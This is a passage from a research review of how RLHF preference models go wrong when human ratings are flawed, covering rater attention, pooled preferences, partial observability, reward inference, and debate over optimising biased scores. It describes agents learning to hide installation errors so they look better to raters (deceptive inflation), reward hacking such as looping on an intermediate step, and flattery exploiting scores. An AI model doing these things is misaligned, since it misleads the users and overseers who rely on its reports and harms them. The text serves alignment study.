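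Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose we want to know whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and accept a 5% risk of error. Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least 4 labels if a = 1 and at least 325 if a = 0.1.

If attention is low but the same for every pair, the only harm is this loss of information, because a multiplies all the scores by one number and leaves their order alone. Uneven attention is worse. To see why, go round a loop of comparisons, from A to B, from B to C and back to A. If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the sum round the loop is

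(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

By Xing's cycle condition, scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. These sums are usually nonzero when attention varies from pair to pair.

Xing's main example has no defaults and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Raters easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing what makes A good. In every pair, the majority prefers the better answer. But no set of scores fits these log-odds exactly, because they would have to sum to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, and they sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. If raters compare the three pairs equally often and C's score is fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. The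 preference model therefore ranks B first, even though A is the best answer and the majority prefers it to B.

The reversal also occurs with larger numbers. For ε = 0.4, the exact fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11.

| Pair | True gap | Attention (a) | Share who choose the better answer | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
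| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fit gets the share for each pair wrong but each answer's total right. A's shares of wins against B and C add up to 120% in both columns, while B's shares against A and C add up to 128%. B comes out ahead of A because it beats C so decisively.

The order also depends on the mix of pairs, even when the raters and their values stay the same. For small ε, A moves into first place if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

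A failed cycle test suggests that something other than scores is driving the choices, but a pass does not rule out systematic error. For example, raters might add a fixed bonus to any answer in a familiar format, regardless of which answer it competes with. If their attention is even, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, so the test does not detect this error.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models. He found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred.

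This is decent evidence that no single scale describes these votes exactly, though one scale accounts for most of the variation. It is weak evidence about attention. The votes come from many prompts and many visitors, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them can create cycles by itself. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where he expects evaluation to be hardest, but that result was not statistically significant, and mathematical prompts showed no excess. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall finding.

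### Hidden differences between raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies pooling. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the preference model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This is a version of a well-known voting rule. It also explains Xing's reversal, because in the table above A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%.

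A Borda count does not directly account for how much people care. If option A benefits 51% of people by 1, option B benefits the other 49% by 10, and everyone votes for the option that benefits them, A wins 51% of comparisons and scores 0.04 higher. Yet the average benefit is 0.51 from A and 4.9 from B. With β = 100, a policy that initially chooses the two equally often will end up choosing A about 98% of the time.

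Processing the same votes differently would not solve this. If the 51% gained 10 from A and the 49% gained 1 from B, the votes would be identical, but A would be the better choice on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns comparisons of this kind into scores will rank answers wrongly by average utility for some population, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that the fitted model can misrank answers even when the majority in every pair prefers the answer with higher average utility. The model's ranking does match the ranking by average utility if hidden differences behave like independent noise with the same spread for every answer.

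Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. RLHF would then train the chatbot to mention it less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who can't afford college without the grant.

Some randomness in people's choices can help a preference model account for how strongly they prefer an option. Suppose each person in the example of A and B chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to their benefits. The people who gain 1 from A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 from B choose it almost always. A's share of choices drops to 37%, and the fitted model ranks B first. But choices stop reflecting the strength of preferences once people are nearly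 certain to choose the option they prefer. If all the benefits are five times as large, A's share is back at 50.7%, and the model wrongly ranks A first again.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average utility this can lose in the worst case. In their model, each user's utilities range from 0 to 1, and a number, here called k, sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At k = 5, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about k/2, or 2.5 at k = 5.

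For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the worst case is at least about k when k is large. If the policy must stay near the starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially with k. These worst cases involve extreme populations, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how much real populations lose.

The mix of answers shown to raters also matters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes two equally large groups. One values answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, 5. With unlimited data, a preference model also ranks B highest if C makes up 2% of the answers raters see, but it ranks A above B if C makes up 4%.

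In another of their examples, every rater values a medium-length summary at 1. A third of raters value a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, another third value the short one at 4 and the long one at 0, and the rest value both at 0. The medium summary has a lower average value than the other two, 1 compared with 1.33, but it ranks first because it wins slightly over half its comparisons. These results also hold for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model.

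Differences in the instructions given to raters change how real preference models behave. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied models trained on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined model's training data didn't indicate which question each rater was answering, so its scores were a compromise between the two.

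Whether a Borda count is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from raters. If the developer uses their choices as evidence about average welfare, a Borda count can mislead badly. If raters have the authority to decide, a 51% majority may be a legitimate mandate, and a rule that favours whoever cares most has its own dangers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Even then, nobody has deliberately chosen this voting rule, and it gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

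### Raters who see only part of the result

Even a single attentive rater may lack information. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages behind it, and someone who rates a software agent may see only a log. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected true reward under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same visible record, the fitted score converges on this expected reward, up to a constant, and training a policy on that score teaches it to look good to the rater.

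Overestimation is how much better a result looks to the rater than it is, and underestimation is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when the trained policy increases average overestimation and looks better to the rater than the best policy does.
- **Overjustification** occurs when the trained policy reduces average underestimation but earns less true reward than the best policy.

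In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons, who co-wrote the paper and illustrated both with a child told to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification is detouring through the living room with the broom so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see the cleaning. Neither definition requires the AI system to intend anything or to understand the rater. The system can learn either behaviour by trial and error if training rewards it.

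Two software tasks, adapted from Lang and colleagues with invented numbers, show how each failure arises. A user asks an agent to install a program, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10. A failure is worth −2 if the error message is visible and −5 if it is suppressed, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

Installing openly is worth 4 on average (half of 10 plus half of −2), and suppressing errors is worth 2.5. But when an installation fails silently, the rater sees only a log that doesn't mention the program. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent suppressed a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the step, the silent failure seems worth −1 to the rater, and suppressing errors seems worth 4.5. Because that is more than 4, RLHF will train the agent to hide errors. It would not if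 the rater put the chance of a suppressed failure above 40%.

In the other task, the installation always works and is worth 10, but the standard log records only errors, so an empty log could mean success or a skipped step. The agent can produce a detailed log instead, which annoys the rater and lowers the value to 7. If the rater thinks an empty log means success only 60% of the time, a successful installation with an empty log looks worth only 6 to the rater, and the agent will learn to produce the detailed log. Raters who trust a silent log too little therefore encourage padding in this task, whereas too much trust encourages concealment in the first.

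Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy is not among those that look best. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

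The theorem depends on the rater being wrong about how the agent behaves. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would realise that silence meant a suppressed failure, so apparent and true value would coincide on average. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated raters, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how common it is.

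### What more data, larger models or a different formula could repair

More comparisons of neglected pairs fill gaps in coverage. But when raters pay uneven attention, differ from one another or can't see part of the result, more data of the same kind won't change what the model converges on. Changing the mix of pairs can change it, as with Xing's three answers, but a developer would have to know the right ranking already to know which mix to trust.

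A larger preference model can help if the relevant context is in its input. If students mention their family's income in the conversation, a capable model can learn when the Pell Grant matters. But a larger model still can't represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, if it gives each answer a single score, because the score differences around any cycle sum to zero.

Nash learning from human feedback can remove that restriction because its model predicts the winner of each pair directly. The method looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In Xing's example it would choose A, since A wins both its comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion stays at about k/2, the lowest possible, even when the policy must remain close to the starting model. It follows raters' choices more faithfully, but that doesn't help when the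 choices themselves are misleading. In the example where 51% gain 1 and 49% gain 10, it would still choose the option with the lower average benefit if everyone votes for what benefits them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range signals that something hidden is affecting the ratings. On the Anthropic data, one version of this method preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of jailbreak prompts when the researchers used average scores, but only 13.4% when they used the bottom of each range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Using the bottom of the range works here because caution is sensible when helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, but a wide range does not show which raters to follow in general.

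When raters see only part of what an agent does, developers could build the raters' beliefs about the rest into the formula. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated versions of their installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm if the rater's choices would identify the true reward when the beliefs are known exactly, but sometimes the choices can't identify it even then. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours suppression would then fit the data as well as the correct one.

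Other repairs require changing how raters are asked. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split among anonymous raters could come from people choosing at random, from two groups with firm opposing preferences, or from people with no preference who were forced to choose. Asking the same raters again reveals the two firm groups, and letting raters abstain reveals those without a preference. Neither change would expose an error the raters share. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate true reward from attention and defaults without further assumptions.

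## Whether values can be separated from human error

Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot separate true reward from attention and defaults. This is an instance of an older problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the reward someone is pursuing by watching them act. Rating an answer is also behaviour, so results about inverse reinforcement learning apply to preference models too.

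### Why complete data on behaviour would not be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, poses a simplified version of the problem in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asks how to work out, even roughly, what that person wants. He considers even this "easy" version far from solved.

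Suppose we had a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. A system that copied it would perform as well as the person and make the same mistakes. To do better, the system would need to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, and the table doesn't mark them. Machine learning normally selects the model that predicts best, but two accounts of someone's mistakes can predict exactly the same behaviour, and then we can't use accuracy to choose between them. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair".

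For the raters who picked the fluent wrong answer, the table would also show what they would pick after someone points out the mistake, after a persuasive but misleading explanation, or after a sleepless night. Their choice after the correction is the natural one to treat as real, but more entries wouldn't establish that it is. As with informed preferences, it is clearer which entry to use for factual questions than for personal advice.

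Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Cognitive science might one day answer the question of how people depart from it, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

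### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) formalises this difficulty as a theorem. It describes a person by a reward R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, the rule that turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Behaviour is the planner applied to the reward, written p(R). An observer who knows the behaviour completely still has to infer both R and p from it.

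Every possible reward fits the observed behaviour if we choose a matching planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 1 and 12. At the extreme, a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward is, fits any reward.

For a rater who picked the fluent wrong answer, the candidate explanations include the following.

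| How the rater turns values into choices | What the rater values | Was the choice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the most valued answer | Whatever the rater picks | No |
| Always picks the least valued answer | Whatever the rater rejects | Yes |
| Makes fixed choices, whatever their value | Nothing | The question has no meaning |
| Picks the more valued answer if errors are visible, and otherwise goes by fluency | Accuracy | Yes |
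| Picks the less valued answer if errors are visible, and otherwise goes by fluency | Inaccuracy | No, by luck |

All five rows predict the same clicks. The top row describes a perfectly rational rater, and the row below it describes a perfectly anti-rational rater with the opposite values. The last two rows are related in the same way. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that maps each reward to the behaviour p would produce for the opposite reward. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel.

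An observer who guesses the wrong reward function can do great harm. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, contains a short proof. Suppose the best achievable result under a reward function R is +10 and the worst is −10. Under −R these swap places. An AI system that scores x under R scores −x under −R, so it falls short of the best result by 10 − x under R and by 10 + x under −R. The two shortfalls always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall. Since R and −R both fit the behaviour, the observer can't rule out a shortfall that large.

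### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this approach fails to separate values from human error. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward fit a person's behaviour, a short instruction to run the planner on the reward will generate that behaviour. No fitting explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A short instruction can also turn the behaviour into a degenerate explanation, such as "the person values doing exactly this, and always does what they value", so degenerate explanations are about as simple as any fitting explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so a sensible explanation is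 about as complex as its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments, but no proof, for their conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. The sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is in different situations. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, which suggests that a sensible explanation contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't supply. If the conjecture is false, simplicity would no longer count against the sensible explanation, but it still wouldn't be enough to identify it.

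The measure also depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation would be the simplest in a language invented to express it with a single symbol. The theorem holds for languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code.

### What the proof assumes, and what would get round it

The observer in the theorem already knows everything about the person's behaviour and surroundings, so more data would change nothing. The result depends on the observer knowing nothing about the planner. If we rule out anti-rational planners, the reversed explanations disappear. The Bradley-Terry model goes further and specifies the planner completely, as one that noisily chooses the option with the higher reward. If the model is true, comparisons therefore determine the scores up to a constant. The theorem doesn't contradict that result, but it shows how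 much the result depends on the assumption about the planner.

Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values a person is likely to have, and no observation can establish them. People constantly attribute wishes and mistakes to one another and often agree about them. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must be relying on shared assumptions of this kind. One useful assumption for ratings might be that the order of two answers on a screen has no value in itself. Another might be that a choice is a mistake if the rater withdraws it on learning a relevant fact.

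Asking people what they value doesn't separate their values from their errors, because their answers are also behaviour and may contain errors too. A developer who trusts what people say over what they click assumes that people report their values more accurately than they act on them. This is often reasonable, but people's judgements of their own rationality also change. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

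The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour. Evidence about the brain might favour some planners over others, but someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

The theorem rules out learning values without any assumptions about people, but leaves open whether modest assumptions would be enough. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few will be. How much this helps depends on how accurate the assumptions must be.

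### How wrong a model of people can be

In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a learner misjudges what a person values because it wrongly assumes that her errors are random. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. The first learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring enough about the task to justify the effort. A second learner allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care enough. When Alice finally does the work, the first learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started.

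A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any data and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

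The construction is contrived. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, as if a driver had a special liking for the precise steering angles that someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and prove a favourable result under a condition that excludes it:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between actual and modelled behaviour.

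The divergence is again the KL divergence, and c is a positive constant. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a consistent direction. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but in their simulations of short-sighted and overconfident people, more accurate models of the person gave more accurate estimates of the reward.

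The researchers also tested ten people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The result is encouraging, but the reward in this test was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than human values.

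The favourable bound also relies on much of what Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be missing. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine a unique reward if the model of the person were right. They also measure the divergence at the true reward, by comparing what the person does with what the model predicts someone with those values would do. A model that treats the person as anti-rational predicts their behaviour perfectly when paired with reversed values, but does terribly on this measure, which pairs it with the true ones. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate the divergence, so the bound shows that improving a roughly correct model is worthwhile but gives no way to recognise one.

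Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a 2024 sequel, where they worked out which errors in the model of a person are harmless. Misjudging how noisy the person is does little harm, because it only scales the inferred reward up or down. But being slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future can lead to very large errors. At any given discount rate, some rewards differ only in timing. One gives a reward now, another gives a correspondingly larger one later, and both lead to the same behaviour. A learner with the wrong rate will treat some rewards as interchangeable when they are not. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the discount rate do limited harm, but their assumptions ruled out this ambiguity.

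Developers could also try to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a neural network as the planner and simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. The method still needed outside information. In one version, the network first practised on tasks for which the researchers supplied the true reward. In the other, it started as a model of a nearly optimal person and adjusted from there. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Better networks should plan more precisely, but they would need the same outside information.

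### Ratings that mix goals with beliefs

Even unbiased people act on their beliefs, and an observer can't see those beliefs any more than their values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. A similar problem arises when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Even when raters see everything, their beliefs about what will happen next affect their ratings.

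*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might make the same choice because she enjoys vegetables or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, a good assistant will cook them more often, and if she doesn't, it will look for healthier ice cream.

A small example with three states shows how this can go wrong. An agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, reaches a high-value goal, and returns to waiting. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 30 moves on average. A full cycle then takes 32 moves on average and brings 19, or about 0.59 per move, which is the best the agent can do. Staying in the intermediate state brings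 −1 per move, which is the worst it can do.

Suppose people compare single moves and judge each one by everything it is likely to lead to, while the standard method assumes they judge only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned score of each state is then its long-run value, up to a constant. With the numbers above, and the waiting state set to 0, the intermediate step scores 17.8 and the goal 19.4. An agent trained on these scores can earn 17.8 per move by staying at the intermediate step but only about 1.2 per move by completing the cycle, so it stays and gets the worst possible result by the true reward.

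Even a small confusion of this kind can keep the agent at the intermediate step. Suppose the scores match the true rewards except that this step gets +1 instead of −1. The agent then earns 1 per move by staying there and 21/32, about 0.66, by completing the cycle, so it stays.

This failure requires a goal the agent can rarely reach and an intermediate step it can repeat. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback, climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards recovery, and the therapist can earn a high score by repeatedly prompting a patient to do so, whereas a patient who recovers stops coming. It is unclear how often deployed systems meet these conditions.

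Raters may also consider how capable they think the AI system is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly but much worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car will recommend the cliff road, and training will then teach the car to take it even though it sometimes swerves.

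To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, they showed some participants a video of the car driving well, others a video of it crashing, and a control group no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, which could have distorted the comparison if the videos affected people's confidence as well as their choices.

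In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how clumsy an agent was and how clumsy the rater thought it was. For the clumsiest agents, training worked best when the rater's belief was correct. But for an agent that made random moves 10% of the time, training worked best when the rater wrongly thought it was flawless. So accurate beliefs help less consistently than the cliff example suggests. The example still shows that a rating can be right for one version of an AI system and wrong for the next, even if the rater's values stay the same.

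### What restores convergence, and at what price

Some theorists have proved that a learner can recover the true reward from flawed human behaviour. Each proof relies on information or an assumption that ordinary ratings don't provide.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, adds an oracle that flags the questions on which raters are biased, which in his model are a fraction α of all questions. On each of these, one answer is worth ½ + γ and the other ½ − γ, and raters choose the better answer with probability ½ − ε, so they choose the worse one more often than not. His main claim is that any learner with a limited number of labels has a loss of at least γ/5 without the oracle, and can avoid this loss with it.

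The proof in the September 2025 version supports less than this. A learner that gets every biased question wrong loses 2αγ on average. If 1% of questions are biased (α = 0.01), that is 0.02γ, a tenth of the supposed minimum. The proof also shows only that the chance of error after Q labels is at least ½e^(−8αQε²), which falls towards zero as Q grows. A learner without the oracle therefore needs at least on the order of 1/(αε²) labels to make error unlikely, which is 10,000 if α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The proof doesn't show that the loss is permanent or that the number of labels needed grows exponentially.

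The oracle's flags are also not enough to restore convergence. Gaikwad's algorithm collects many labels on the flagged questions and follows the majority, but in his model the majority on those questions prefers the worse answer, so the learner would have to know to do the opposite. Knowing where raters go wrong and in which direction does restore convergence, but that knowledge amounts to a model of their mistakes.

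Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, use spot checks to adjust how much weight each rater gets. As in the earlier rating model, systematic bias in the ratings doesn't average out, so a learner that only maximises ratings can keep losing true reward. Their method occasionally compares every rater's score with an independent check and multiplies the rater's weight by e^(−η × discrepancy), where η sets how quickly trust changes.

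If the biased raters' average discrepancy exceeds that of the truthful raters by a margin m, the biased raters lose influence exponentially fast, even if they are the majority. For example, if 80% of raters are biased, η is 0.1 and m is 0.5, the biased raters have less than 1% of the total weight after 120 checks.

This requires some truthful raters whose judgments fit the checks better than the other raters' do. If every rater misses the same subtle errors, there are no better raters to give more weight. For their result about raters who adapt strategically, Ghasemi and Crowley also assume that the checks are unbiased estimates of the true reward. But they describe the checks as simple, verifiable matters, such as facts and safety limits, and the true reward as too complex to specify. A rater could therefore pass every factual check and still reward flattery.

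Another approach is to observe people as they learn from experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. In one version, the viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the viewer's favourite by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. But no observer can guarantee to recover the rest of the viewer's values, because someone who settles on thrillers will watch them whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

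In the other version, the viewer keeps choosing somewhat randomly but picks better-liked films more often, and their estimates of how much they like each kind converge on the truth. An observer who knows how random the choices are and fixes the overall level of the scores can then recover the full reward from how often the viewer chooses each kind. The random variation is informative for the same reason as in the Bradley-Terry model.

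Raters often fail to meet these conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people experience the true reward of each choice and learn from it. A viewer finds out whether a film was boring, but a rater who approves a fluent wrong answer usually moves on to the next pair without discovering the mistake, and so has no reason to improve.

Assistance games take a more general approach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI system work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible reward, and a model of how the person would act on each one. It updates these probabilities as it observes the person, and while it is uncertain, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. If the prior includes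 the true reward, and the person's behaviour distinguishes it from the alternatives, the system's beliefs converge on it.

If the prior excludes the truth, the system can become certain of something false. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues as evidence that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant considers only two kinds of user. Users who value accuracy choose a correct answer over a fluent wrong one 80% of the time, and users who value polish do so 40% of the time. The actual user values accuracy but notices only a quarter of the mistakes, and so chooses the correct answer 47.5% of the time, like the raters in the first worked example.

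An assistant that starts with even odds that the user values polish will raise them to about 20,000 to 1 after 40 choices, 19 of them for the correct answer. It will then assign almost no value to asking a question, and if the user objects to a polished wrong answer, it will tend to treat the objection as noise.

A designer could expand the prior to include users who value accuracy but miss mistakes. That would prevent the false certainty, but a user who mildly prefers polish might also choose the correct answer 47.5% of the time, and the assistant could never distinguish the two users from more choices of the same kind. The assistant could instead point out the mistake and ask the user to choose again. The second choice would show which kind of user this is only if the designer had already decided that people's choices are better evidence of their values after they see a mistake than before.

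## The dispute over what a capable learner takes from flawed ratings

The impossibility theorem shows that many explanations fit a person's behaviour, but a neural network trained on that behaviour learns only one of them. Which one it learns depends on the concepts it has already formed and on how it tends to generalise. Researchers disagree, mostly in essays and online exchanges, about whether it will learn something close to people's values or an accurate model of how people rate.

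### Yudkowsky's claim and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the pessimistic answer in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts those errors and gives higher scores to outputs that cause them. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised these scores would kill the raters.

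The argument holds only if raters' errors are regular, better learners fit those errors, and strong optimisation finds them. There is good evidence of regular errors, such as the preference for long and fluent answers, although some of the inconsistency described earlier looks like random noise. Better preference models fit regular errors almost by definition, and an error simple enough to describe in a few words can be learned from little data.

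The formula for the ideal policy shows how optimisation amplifies scoring errors. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers contains a flattering phrase that adds 3 points to the score without improving the answer, and that all answers otherwise score the same. The trained policy uses the phrase in 2% of its answers when the optimisation strength β is 1, and in 99.97% when β is 5.

This step, like most of the dispute, concerns the policy and not the preference model. Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce a system whose goal is high ratings. Elsewhere on MIRI's list he argues that training on an exact target doesn't make that target the system's goal. His example is natural selection, which favoured only reproductive success and yet produced people who use contraception. He adds that failed predictions correct a false belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits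 the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Item 20 therefore covers only the case in which the system does adopt the training target as its goal, and he also expects disaster if it doesn't. He and his MIRI colleagues still consider superintelligent AI very likely to pursue the wrong goals (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*).

### Whether a slightly wrong score is dangerous

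*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) records an exchange between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Tyre asked why a score that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, since a preference model with systematic errors might only lose some value wherever it is wrong.

Wentworth replied that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the ratings are nearly right. He thinks an approximate score is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want.

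A short calculation supports him. If every score is within 0.5 of the true reward, the output with the highest score has a true reward at most 1 below the best possible. This is because the best output's score is at most 0.5 too low, and the highest-scoring output's score is at most 0.5 too high. Stronger optimisation cannot push the loss above 1. But if the scores are exact for all but one output in a million, and far too high for that one, a policy under strong enough optimisation will produce it.

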